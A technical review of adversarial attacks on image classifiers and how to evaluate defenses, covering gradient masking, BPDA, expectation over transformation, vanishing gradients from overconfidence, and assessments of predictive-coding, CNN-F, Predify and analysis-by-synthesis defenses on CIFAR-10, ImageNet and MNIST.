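Suppose a loop cleans a two-pixel image by pulling the pixels together until both equal their average. At the cleaned image, the loss rises by 3 per unit added to the first pixel and falls by 1 per unit added to the second. Each original pixel contributes half its value to both cleaned pixels, so the true gradient for each original pixel is ½ · 3 − ½ · 1 = 1, and the attacker should brighten both. Replacing the loop with the identity in the backward pass gives (3, −1) instead. PGD then brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by the same amount, which changes neither the average nor the loss.

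A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which leaves much more room for such errors. If all entries of the true gradient have the same magnitude and a share r of the approximation's signs are correct, a small PGD step raises the loss 2r − 1 times as much as it would with every sign correct. The attacker gets a fifth of the possible gain when 60% of the signs are correct, and does no better than random noise at 50%.

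Croce and colleagues warn that the identity can be a weaker approximation when a defense runs for many iterations. Lee and Kim's results support this. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, four purification defenses had 47% to 81% robust accuracy against BPDA, but 0% to 47% against attacks that used gradients through the actual process or a shortened version of it. The shortened version removes the same total amount of noise in fewer denoising steps, so that the attacker has enough memory to backpropagate through it. This approximation is much closer to the defense than the identity is, but *ADBM* (2024) criticizes it because it still doesn't give the full gradient.

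The true gradient doesn't always give the strongest attack, though, so an attacker has to try both it and BPDA. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that clean an image by compressing and rebuilding it. One of them did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defense, but its accuracy collapsed under BPDA with simpler replacements. Against another, the true gradient gave the strongest attack or came close, except at 16/255, where BPDA with a U-Net (a network that turns one image into another) was sometimes stronger.

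### Gradients from the intermediate states

A purifier produces a series of images s_1, …, s_T on the way to its final one. BPDA with the identity uses the classifier's gradient at s_T only. An attacker can instead average the gradients over the whole series:

(1/T) · Σ_t ∇L(f(s_t), y), with each gradient evaluated at s_t.

Croce and colleagues used this average against a purifier with a reported robust accuracy of 51.02% and reduced it to 3.7%. They attribute this drop to the average pushing every intermediate image toward a wrong class, which leaves the purifier no good image to pass through on its way to the final one. Computing the average takes one classifier gradient per round but no derivative of the purifier. *DiffAttack* also adds a loss at the intermediate steps, so part of its gradient has a shorter path back to the image.

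Averaging gradients across iterations can also weaken an attack. Yang and colleagues tested it on an equilibrium network that did converge. When the network's output was computed from its final state, an attack using that state's gradient left 42.67% accuracy, while one averaging the gradients from all the states left 51.52%. When they changed the network to compute its output from the average of its states, the averaged gradient became the stronger attack, leaving 47.12% accuracy compared with 49.02% for the final-state gradient. Averaging is most useful when the intermediate states affect the output in a way that the final-state gradient doesn't capture.

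### Averaging over random draws

If a defense draws random numbers, the gradient from one run is only right for the numbers drawn in that run. Expectation over transformation (EoT) aims at the average result instead. Writing f_r for the classifier with random draw r, and E_r for the average over all draws, the attacker uses

∇_x E_r[L(f_r(x), y)] = E_r[∇_x L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ_i ∇_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y).

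The random error in this average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. Lee and Kim used 20 runs for each of 200 PGD steps, or 4,000 forward and backward runs of the defense per image. Athalye and colleagues found that only ten runs gave useful gradients for a defense that randomly switches off units in the network.

A randomized defense can look strong when the attack uses too few random draws. Another of the ICLR 2018 defenses randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizings, and they described an attack over many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled from the full range of resizings and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong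 ten times out of ten.

An attacker can combine EoT with any of the other methods. For a random purifier with a non-differentiable step, for example, the attacker averages BPDA gradients over several runs. Averaging reduces the noise in these gradients but doesn't correct an error that is the same in every run.

### A gradient that rounds to zero

Some loops are differentiable but still mask the gradient by making the classifier very confident. With two classes, let m be the logit margin, the right class's score minus the other class's score before the classifier converts scores to probabilities. The right class then has probability p = 1/(1 + e^{−m}), and the derivative of the cross-entropy, −log p, with respect to m is −(1 − p).

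Now suppose a defense doubles the margin six times, from 0.5 to 32. Single-precision arithmetic, which most neural networks use, cannot represent any number between about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1. The last column of the table shows 1 − p after p is rounded to single precision.

| Doublings | Margin | Exact probability of the wrong class | 1 − p in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
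| 3 | 4 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.13 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 32 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 |

After five doublings the gradient is off by about 6%. After the sixth, p rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The doublings don't move the decision boundary, though, because the predicted class changes only when the margin crosses zero, and doubling a number never changes its sign. Any perturbation that moved the original margin from 0.5 to −0.1 still makes the defended classifier misclassify the image, now with high confidence.

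The attacker can recover the gradient by using the negative margin, −m, as the loss. Its derivative with respect to the final margin is −1 at any level of confidence, and the six doublings multiply this by 64 without changing the sign. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep the cross-entropy but first divide all the scores by the current margin, treated as a constant, and multiply them by a chosen scale. With a scale of 1, the margin of 32 becomes 1 and 1 − p becomes 0.27. Cross-entropy can still be useful against randomized defenses. Croce and Hein note that it lowers the classifier's confidence in the right class, which helps when a single wrong answer is not enough.

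When a classifier computes a separate score for each class, as many do, the gradient disappears in two stages as the margin grows. At a margin of 32, the part for the right class, p − 1, rounds to zero, but the part for the wrong class is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which single precision can still represent. The attacker therefore gets a distorted gradient, with information about how to raise the wrong score but not how to lower the right one. At larger margins both parts vanish. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) traced this in a network that decides whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One image with a margin of 97.8 had a gradient of exactly zero, while a similar image with a margin of 36.6 had a nonzero gradient.

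Ordinary training had made the ballot network this confident, without any defense. Defensive distillation, an early defense, had a similar effect by design. It trains a network with its scores divided by a constant, the temperature, and removes the division at test time, which multiplies the scores by that constant. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) showed that an existing attack, with a small correction, succeeded 86% of the time, and concluded that distilled networks were no more secure than ordinary ones.

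### Attacks that use only scores or labels

An attacker who doesn't trust the gradient can use a black-box attack. These attacks can be score-based, such as Square Attack, or label-based, such as RayS, which searches for a direction in which the predicted class changes within the size limit. Both kinds work the same way regardless of how many rounds the loop has or whether it is differentiable. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found that both can succeed with losses that are hard to differentiate.

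Extreme confidence can also defeat a score-based attack. If the probability of the right class rounds to 1 for every nearby image, the attacker can't tell which changes help. A label-based attack doesn't have this problem. Croce and colleagues used one, RayS, on a defense that alters each image to raise the classifier's confidence in its own first answer. The defense's reported robust accuracy was 79.2%. RayS reduced it to 66.6%, the same as for the static model without the defense.

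Attacking without gradients can take a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues allowed RayS 10,000 queries per image, and every query runs the whole loop. If the loop takes 100 times as much computation as the static model, attacking one image takes as much as up to a million ordinary classifications. A search that stops early may miss perturbations that an attack with good gradients would have found in a few dozen steps. Randomness in the defense also makes it harder to tell whether a change to the image helped.

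### Signs that the gradient is masked

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking, including a one-step attack that outperforms an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so it should never do worse unless its gradients are misleading. The designers of the purifier that fell to 3.7% had often found a one-step attack stronger than PGD.

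Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks either, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. In an extreme example, Square Attack reduced the equilibrium network's accuracy to 5.95%, while PGD reduced it only to 79.97%. The gap was much smaller for an adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding, which had 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack and 67% against perturbations transferred from another network. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce its accuracy to 30%.

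A third sign is accuracy that stays above zero when the researcher removes the size limit, since the attacker can then replace the picture with one of another class. Mahmood and colleagues attacked one of their ballot networks using the cross-entropy loss and measured 16.8% accuracy with a limit of 4/255, but 64.4% when every pixel could take any value, although giving the attacker more freedom should never raise accuracy. When they used the margin as the loss, accuracy was 0% at 4/255 and at every larger limit.

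Random search is another check. If trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit finds errors that a gradient attack missed, the gradient is probably unreliable. Athalye and colleagues saw at least one of these signs in every gradient-masking defense they knew of, but they caution that the list may not cover every case.

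## Do generative feedback and predictive coding make a network robust?

Generative feedback that has learned to reconstruct ordinary images should reproduce the main features of a picture but not an attacker's perturbation. Moving the earlier layers' activity toward the reconstruction could therefore undo part of the attack. But the reconstruction starts from the network's own representation of the image, so it can also reinforce an error in that representation.

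CNN-F and Predify are two of the best-known designs with generative feedback. Both draw on predictive coding, a theory of the visual cortex that Rao and Ballard set out in 1999.

### Which way the predictions run

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it, and the part that the prediction misses serves as an error signal that corrects the higher layer. Write I for the image, r for the activity of the layer that predicts it, U for the feedback weights, and r_td for the value of r that the next layer up expects. The weights stay fixed while the network adjusts r to reduce

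E = a · ‖I − φ(Ur)‖² + b · ‖r − r_td‖²,

where φ is a nonlinear function and a and b set the balance. The first term is small when r reproduces the image, and the second is small when r matches the expectation. The one-pixel loop in the previous section is a minimal example, with an expected value of zero.

When all activity starts at zero, there are no predictions yet. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) points out that the first step is then the same weighted sum as in an ordinary forward pass, and later steps refine it. An attack on the first pass therefore corrupts the loop's starting point, and the defense depends on later steps to recover.

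*Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025) describes predictive coding networks as hierarchical generative models. But many machine learning researchers reverse the direction of prediction, so that each layer predicts the next one up, from the image toward the label, mostly to train networks without backpropagation. *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (2024) notes that the literature is ambiguous about which direction counts as "forward". The direction matters for a defense because it determines whether the feedback loop has any effect at test time.

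### When the loop reduces to one forward pass

Suppose the predictions run from the image to the label. Let x_0 be the image, x_l the activity of layer l, and φ(W_l x_{l−1}) the prediction of that activity from the layer before. The network adjusts its activity to reduce the sum of squared errors,

F = Σ_l ‖x_l − φ(W_l x_{l−1})‖².

During training, the input layer is fixed to the image and the output layer to the correct label. The activity of the layers in between adjusts to fit both as well as it can, and the weights then change to reduce the remaining errors. At test time there is no label, so the output layer's activity adjusts too.

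Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, proved that when the output layer is free to change, every layer settles at exactly the value an ordinary forward pass would give it. The output layer has nothing above it, so it moves until it equals the value predicted for it and its error is zero. The layer below then receives no error from above, so it moves to its own predicted value. The same argument applies to each layer down to the image.

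For example, in a network with one unit per layer, no nonlinearity, and weights of 2 and 3, a forward pass on an input of 1 gives h = 2 in the hidden layer and o = 6 at the output. The energy is (h − 2)² + (o − 3h)². If training fixes the output at a target of 10, the hidden unit settles at 3.2, between the 2 from the forward pass and the 3.33 that would produce the target. At test time nothing fixes o, so both terms fall to zero at h = 2 and o = 6. If the network starts from a forward pass, it already has these values, and the inference loop doesn't change them.

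A network that runs this loop until it settles gives the same answers as the static network with the same weights, and its exact gradients are also the same, so an attacker can ignore the loop. If the network looked more robust when attacked through the loop than through the forward pass, the difference would be due to gradient masking. Training by predictive coding may still lead to different weights than backpropagation does, and those weights may be more or less robust, but the static network with those weights would be just as robust. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (Cardoni and Leroux, 2025) uses this equivalence to train a network with backpropagation and then fine-tune it with predictive coding, which works because both methods produce the same kind of model at test time.

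The equivalence fails if the loop stops before it settles, or if the energy contains something besides prediction errors. *PotentialEP* (2026) builds on the second exception, noting that any error introduced at the top spreads down through all the layers. The equivalence also fails when the predictions run toward the image. The higher layers can rarely generate a few thousand pixel values exactly, so some error remains and the settled state depends on how the network balances it.

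Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, used a network whose predictions run toward the image to clean attacked images for a separate classifier. They first held the attacked image fixed at the input, then released it and let the network change the pixels as it settled. They tested this on perturbed MNIST handwritten digits, all of which had fooled a classifier. A fully connected classifier got 81% of the cleaned images right, and a convolutional one got 84%.

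But they computed the perturbations on the classifier alone, so this was a transfer attack that ignored the cleaning step. An adaptive attacker would include that step, for example by using BPDA with the identity. The images were also limited to those that the predictive coding network had classified correctly before the attack. The network's test accuracy was 74.22% on MNIST and only 22.59% on CIFAR-10, so this selection leaves out more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 test set. They tested the other images separately.

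### How CNN-F works

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, added generative feedback to a convolutional neural network (CNN) and called the result CNN-F. It tries to make three things agree: the label y, the features h that the first few layers compute from the image, and a set of latent variables z. The latent variables hold details that the label leaves out, such as where in each small patch the strongest response occurred. The three are self-consistent when each is the most probable value given the other two:

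ŷ = argmax p(y | ĥ, ẑ), ĥ = argmax p(h | ŷ, ẑ), ẑ = argmax p(z | ĥ, ŷ).

If a perturbation makes the network classify a picture of a cat as a truck, the features it generates from the label "truck" should match the picture poorly, and the feedback loop can use that mismatch to revise the classification.

The probabilities come from a generative model that works down from the label to the features, using the classifier's own weights in reverse. Writing g(ℓ) for the generated activity at layer ℓ, each feedback step computes

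g(ℓ − 1) = W(ℓ)ᵀ (z(ℓ) ⊙ g(ℓ)),

where Wᵀ is the transposed convolution and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of z is 0 or 1, so it either blocks a unit's activity or lets it pass down.

The feedback also changes how the forward pass works. An ordinary network applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch. CNN-F replaces them with versions that depend on the sign of the feedback g at the same place:

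- **AdaReLU** returns max(f, 0) if g ≥ 0 and max(−f, 0) if g < 0, where f is the forward activity.
- **AdaPool** returns the largest value in the patch if g ≥ 0 and the smallest if g < 0.

A forward value of −3 becomes 0 when the feedback is positive and 3 when it is negative. From a patch containing −3, −1, 1 and 2, AdaPool returns 2 when the feedback is positive and −3 when it is negative. Huang and colleagues proved that a CNN with these two operations computes p(y | h, z) for the generative model if all classes are equally common and certain quantities in the model are constant.

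The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Pass the image through the first k layers to get the features h.
2. Run the remaining layers with ordinary ReLU and max pooling to get a first set of class scores and latent variables.
3. Run the feedback pass from the class scores down to layer k. It uses the scores instead of a single chosen label, which preserves the network's uncertainty.
4. Move the features part of the way toward the generated ones: h ← h + η(g(k) − h).
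5. Run the forward pass again with AdaReLU and AdaPool, moving each layer's activity toward its feedback in the same way, f ← f + η(g − f). This gives new scores and latent variables.
6. Return to step 3, and stop after a set number of iterations. The answer comes from the last scores or from the average over all passes.

Huang and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 the online update, and found that it worked better than replacing the features outright (η = 1). For their CIFAR-10 network they used η = 0.1 and two iterations. If the feedback stayed the same, two updates would close only 19% of the gap between the features and their reconstruction. The final state therefore may not be close to self-consistent, and much of the loop's effect may come from the sign changes in AdaReLU and AdaPool.

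### What the attacks on CNN-F found

The first tests used networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, without attacked images. CNN-F was more accurate under attack than a plain CNN, and its predictions improved with more iterations. But the attack was computed on the first forward pass, before any feedback. It should work best on that pass, so later passes should recover some accuracy, just as a transfer attack usually loses some of its effect on a new model.

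Huang and colleagues then combined CNN-F with adversarial training. They attacked the first pass alone and the whole loop on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Besides PGD, they used SPSA, which needs no gradients. It shifts all the pixels by small random amounts, measures how the loss changes, and uses many trials to estimate which way to change the image. The table shows accuracy averaged over three training runs.

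| Attack | CNN | CNN-F, last pass | CNN-F, average of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| PGD on the whole loop | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA on the whole loop | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |
| Transfer from the CNN | – | 66.19% | 67.09% |

Going by the lowest figure in each column, CNN-F scored 48.90% and the CNN scored 42.31%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points for CNN-F. On Fashion-MNIST with a limit of 0.1, the same comparison gave 78.34% or 79.55% for CNN-F and 77.09% for the CNN, a gain of about 1.3 or 2.5 points.

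On CIFAR-10, PGD did no better against the whole loop than against the first pass, and often did much worse. In one configuration, with feedback to an earlier layer, attacking the first pass left 45.61% accuracy and attacking the whole loop left 67.44%. An attacker who can differentiate through the loop also knows the weights of the first pass, so a properly working attack on the loop should never be the weaker of the two. When it is weaker, that is a warning sign of gradient masking. Huang and colleagues suggest that the higher figure may be the relevant one when an attacker cannot see the intermediate passes, but an attacker without access to the network's internals cannot run PGD through the loop either.

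They attribute the weak attacks to AdaReLU and AdaPool not being differentiable, which made the gradients approximate, and to the unrolled network being several times deeper than the original. Approximation seems the more likely cause on CIFAR-10. Two iterations of a 40-layer network come to at most about 200 layers, and attackers routinely compute gradients through static networks of similar depth. The sign-dependent operations are a more serious obstacle. AdaReLU's output jumps from max(f, 0) to max(−f, 0) when g crosses zero, but its derivative with respect to g is zero everywhere else. The gradient therefore does not show how to flip a sign, although flipping signs is one of the main ways the feedback affects the answer.

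The SPSA results support this explanation. For CNN-F with the last pass as its answer, aiming SPSA at the whole loop instead of the first pass lowered accuracy by 17 points, from 68.75% to 51.46%. Making the same change with PGD did not lower accuracy at all. The CNN's accuracy under SPSA was also much higher than the loop's, at 66.61%. The loop evidently had weaknesses, and PGD's gradients were a poor guide to them. The gain from aiming SPSA at the whole loop ranged from none to 17 points across configurations, so it is hard to predict how far a better attack would reduce accuracy. A natural attack to try would be BPDA with a smooth switch between the two branches of AdaReLU on the backward pass.

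Taking the lowest figure in each column also favours CNN-F, because each figure measures accuracy under one attack, whereas AutoAttack's figure combines several. PGD on the first pass and on the loop may break different images, so the share of images CNN-F classifies correctly under both could be well below 48.90%. The CNN has no such gap because the two attacks are the same for it.

The gain may not come entirely from the feedback, because the two networks were trained with different losses. For CNN-F, Huang and colleagues added two terms to the usual loss, the cross-entropy on clean images and a reconstruction loss that pushed the features generated from an attacked image toward those of the clean one. A similar loss might also help a static network, but they did not test this. The training attacks targeted only the first pass, so CNN-F never learned from perturbations designed for the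 loop. The size of the gain also depended on the settings. The lowest accuracy ranged from 44.60% to 48.90% across the reported CIFAR-10 configurations, and the main comparison used the best one.

There appears to be no independent re-evaluation of CNN-F. Its designers tested it more thoroughly than many others test their defenses: they attacked the feedback loop, tried a gradient-free method and reported first-pass results that made their network look worse. That may still not be enough, because in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. The 48.90% figure is best read as an upper bound.

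### Predify

CNN-F requires training a new network. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, instead added feedback to networks that already worked, using a software package of the same name. They divided two classifiers trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, into five and eight blocks of layers, and gave each block a set of feedback weights that reconstruct the activity of the block below. After an ordinary forward pass, each block's activity e_n changes at every timestep according to

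e_n(t + 1) = β · F_n(e_{n−1}(t + 1)) + λ · d_n(t) + (1 − β − λ) · e_n(t) − α · ∇ε_{n−1}(t).

- The **feedforward** term, with weight β, is what the block F_n computes from the current activity of the block below.
- The **feedback** term, with weight λ, is d_n, the next block's reconstruction of e_n.
- The **memory** term keeps part of the previous activity.
- The **error-correction** term, with weight α, changes e_n so that its own reconstruction of the block below becomes more accurate. ε_{n−1} is the mean squared error of that reconstruction.

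The original theory of Rao and Ballard has no feedforward term, and the image affects the higher layers only through prediction errors. Choksi and colleagues found that adding the term made training more stable. It also has by far the largest weight in their default settings, with β = 0.8, compared with λ = 0.1 for feedback and α = 0.01 for error correction. Suppose a unit in the first block gets a feedforward value of 6, which stays constant because the image doesn't change, and a constant feedback value of 3. Without error correction, the unit settles at (0.8 · 6 + 0.1 · 3)/0.9, or about 5.67, so the default feedback moves it only one ninth of the way from the feedforward value to the feedback value.

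Choksi and colleagues trained the feedback weights by freezing the rest of the network and minimizing the reconstruction error on clean images, Σ ‖e_n − d_n‖², measured just after the first forward pass. This requires no labels, attacked images or unrolling. The comparison is also cleaner than the one with CNN-F, because the network is identical to the original classifier at timestep 0, so any later difference comes from the loop.

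The next table shows the accuracy on ImageNet pictures with random Gaussian noise, before any feedback and after 15 timesteps.

| Standard deviation of the noise | VGG16 | VGG16 with feedback | EfficientNetB0 | EfficientNetB0 with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.5 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
| 1 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

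Feedback helped most when EfficientNetB0 was failing on most images without it, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points. Other measurements fit the idea that the feedback loop removes noise. Over time, the reconstructed images moved slightly closer to the clean originals, and the activity in every block moved closer to the activity that the clean images produce.

A broader test used ImageNet-C, which contains 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. With the default settings, the loop reduced errors on four types of added noise but not on average across all 19 types. After Choksi and colleagues tuned the weights of the four terms on images with Gaussian noise, the average improved. They acknowledge that there is no established way to choose the settings. With a third type of network, ResNet, they could improve accuracy on each kind of noise separately but struggled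 to find one set of values that worked for all.

### Predify under attack

For the adversarial tests, Choksi and colleagues selected 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly at every timestep. They ran targeted attacks, giving each picture the same target class at every timestep to make the results comparable. The attacks were random-start PGD under an ℓ2 limit and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, under an ℓ∞ limit. On average, the attacks succeeded less often with more timesteps, though the trend sometimes reversed. The effect was modest, and a slightly larger perturbation overcame it.

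These figures are not robust accuracies, because the selection leaves out every picture that the loop gets wrong without an attack, and EfficientNetB0 makes more such errors with feedback than without. A targeted attack also counts as a failure if the classifier gives a wrong answer other than the target. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that it is classified as a truck, and the loop changes the answer to "bus". The attack's success rate falls, but the classifier is still wrong. Untargeted attacks on all the test pictures would have measured how often the classifier is right under attack, which is what its users care about.

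Extra timesteps might also lower the attack's success rate by making the gradients less useful to it, without making the network more robust. Choksi and colleagues partly addressed this with HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted class, and again saw improvement with more timesteps. But they ran it on only 100 images and one of the two networks. Label-based attacks also need many queries to get close to the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, so a small difference between timesteps could come from the search rather than from the network's robustness.

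Predify describes its models as far from the best defenses available and suggests that this is probably because they used no adversarial training. The aim was to find out whether a mechanism from the brain helps a network that has never seen an attack, and it seems to help a little. This agrees with the comparison by Machiraju and colleagues, in which adversarial training protected better against attacks than generative feedback did.

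Choksi and colleagues also found problems with an earlier predictive coding network for object recognition by Wen, Han and colleagues (2018). It had reached over 70% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with about 60% for a feedforward baseline. But small changes to the baseline's learning rate raised its accuracy to 70%, and adding normalization layers raised it to 72%, level with the recurrent network. The recurrent network's reconstruction errors grew over time instead of shrinking, and its accuracy stayed near chance until the last few timesteps. Wen, Han and colleagues had trained all the weights only to classify at the final timestep, so the feedback was not trained to predict anything.

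### When a network relies on feedback

Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, used the same four-term update to find out when feedback is useful. They froze a network's connection weights and optimized the balance between the terms for each type and level of noise, so if feedback did not help, its weight could fall to zero. In a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the weight on feedback rose with the noise level. Much deeper networks showed the same pattern, with the strongest feedback in the lower blocks and almost none in the higher ones.

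The gains were marginal when all the blocks of a ResNet shared one set of values. With separate values for each block, accuracy rose by about 6 points under the heaviest noise, and by more than 20 points for EfficientNetB0 under heavy Gaussian noise. Alamia and colleagues got these gains by tuning the network to the kind and amount of noise. A defender can't do this against an attacker who chooses the perturbation after seeing the settings.

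Alamia and colleagues tested adversarial robustness only on the three-layer network. They ran each version for ten timesteps and measured the median perturbation size a targeted attack needed to succeed. Attacks needed larger perturbations against versions with strong feedback, which mixes the activity with a reconstruction, than against the feedforward version. Error correction, the distinctive part of predictive coding, did not help on its own and slightly reduced robustness when added to a network with feedback. They suggest that prediction errors emphasize the perturbation because the feedback has learned to reconstruct only clean images, which leaves the attacker's changes in the error.

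Every version ran for ten timesteps to equalize depth, but that doesn't make them equally hard to attack. With a feedforward weight of 1 and no memory or feedback, each timestep recomputes the same answer from the image and discards the previous one, so the gradient passes through the network only once. With feedback and memory, it passes through all ten timesteps. Part of the difference in perturbation size could therefore reflect a harder optimization problem for the attacker.

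### Feedback to the input

Most of these designs send feedback from one layer to the one below, but Calhas and Oliveira (2025), in *Deep Feedback Models*, send it from the output back to the input. Their network runs five times, each time producing an answer and a feedback signal that is attached to the image as extra input for the next run. To keep the loop stable, they multiply each update by a factor that falls exponentially (1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05, 0.02). This fixed schedule makes the state settle whether or not the network's answer has become consistent with the image.

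On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the feedback network reached 41.83% accuracy and a feedforward network reached 36.31%. With the strongest Gaussian noise, which was also present in training, they reached 27.80% and 26.04%. Calhas and Oliveira conclude that feedback makes the network more robust to noise, because the feedback network was more accurate at every noise level. But its lead shrank from 5.52 points without noise to 1.76 with the strongest noise, so it lost more accuracy than the feedforward network did. The results are therefore stronger evidence that feedback improves accuracy than that it improves robustness.

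Calhas and Oliveira also tested whether the feedback or the repetition was responsible. Their control network had the same number of weights and ran for the same number of steps, but its feedback signal was set to zero. On five sets of medical images, the network with feedback beat the control on two, tied on one and did worse on two. On retinal images with eight kinds of corruption, it beat the control on all but Gaussian noise, usually by a small margin. On Gaussian noise, the plain feedforward network beat both. They ran no adversarial attacks, so these results don't show how the network would respond to a perturbation designed for its feedback loop.

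*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports high accuracy under attack, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 against the version of AutoAttack for randomized classifiers, without training on any attacked images. The network combines units that behave like oscillators with a predictive objective during pretraining, so prediction shapes what the network learns. The result is evidence about that combination of units and training, but provides little evidence about whether sending reconstructions back through a network at test time protects it.

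## Is a classifier that explains the image by generating it harder to fool?

CNN-F and Predify use generated activity to correct an ordinary classifier. A generative classifier instead uses its generative model to pick the class that best explains the image. A small change to the pixels should only slightly change how well each class explains the image, so it should rarely change which class the classifier picks.

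### Classification by Bayes' rule

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of class y given the image x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), which measures how probable the image is among images of class y, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x).

The denominator is the same for every class, so the classifier picks the class with the largest p(x | y) · p(y). If all classes are equally common, only p(x | y) matters.

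Suppose each class has a generator G_y that turns a latent code z (a short list of numbers describing details such as slant and stroke width) into a picture. If real images differ from generated ones by Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then

log p(x | z, y) = −‖x − G_y(z)‖² / (2σ²) + constant.

For each class, the classifier searches for the generated picture closest to x. The distance between that picture and x is the reconstruction error, and the classifier picks the class with the smallest error. This description ignores for now that some latent codes are more probable than others.

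For example, a handwritten 3 might be at an ℓ2 distance of 4 from the closest generated 3 and 6 from the closest generated 5. A perturbation of size ε can raise the first distance to at most 4 + ε and lower the second to no less than 6 − ε. These are equal at ε = 1, so a smaller perturbation can't change the answer. In general, the image has to move at least half the difference between the two distances, and it may have to move further. If each generator could produce only one picture, the boundary would lie halfway between the two pictures. The image would be 1 away from the boundary if it lay on the line between them, but 5 away if both pictures lay in the same direction from it.

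This argument depends on two conditions. First, the generator for 5s must be unable to imitate a 3. If it could produce a picture 4.2 away instead of 6, the guaranteed distance would fall from 1 to 0.1. Second, the search must find the best latent code. If the search among 3s got stuck at a picture 7 away, the classifier would answer "5" even though a much better 3 exists, and an attacker could look for perturbations that cause this.

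Even when both conditions hold, an ℓ2 guarantee implies little about robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.3, the usual ℓ∞ limit for MNIST, moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 8.4.

### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier of this kind and called it analysis by synthesis (ABS). They trained a separate variational autoencoder (VAE) on the images of each digit. A VAE consists of an encoder, which proposes latent codes for an image, and a decoder, which generates an image from a code. At test time they discarded the encoders, because an encoder is a neural network that an attacker can fool. For each digit, ABS instead tries 8,000 random latent codes, keeps the best, and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. That comes to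 80,000 trial codes and 500 gradient steps per image. The search maximizes

−‖x − G_y(z)‖² / (2σ²) − (a penalty for improbable codes),

and ABS picks the digit with the highest result. A small constant added to every digit's score before normalization keeps the classifier from being confident about images that no digit explains well.

Schott and colleagues used the argument from the example above, with the penalty included, to calculate a lower bound on the ℓ2 perturbation that each image can withstand. These bounds averaged 0.69. They assume that the search finds the global optimum. Schott and colleagues considered this reasonable because the latent space is small and smooth, but they did not prove it.

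They also ran many attacks, including two new ones. The Latent Descent attack finds the most likely wrong digit, moves the image 1% of the way toward that digit's reconstruction, and repeats until the classifier's answer changes. The Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks until the classifier errs, then restores as many pixels as it can while keeping the image misclassified. They had no exact gradients through the search, so they estimated them numerically, and they acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage.

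The table shows accuracy on MNIST when an image counts as correct only if the classifier still labels it correctly under every attack. "Binarized" classifiers first round each pixel to black or white. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image. The adversarially trained network is the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues.

| Limit on the perturbation | Ordinary network | Ordinary, binarized | Nearest neighbour | Adversarially trained | ABS | Binarized ABS |
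|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| ℓ2 size of 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 53% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| ℓ∞ size of 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 22% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| 12 changed pixels | 19% | 38% | 34% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

ABS did best under the ℓ2 limit, where its lower bound applies. The median ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool it was 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the adversarially trained network. The perturbed images often looked partway between two digits, as expected if an attacker has to move the image toward another class.

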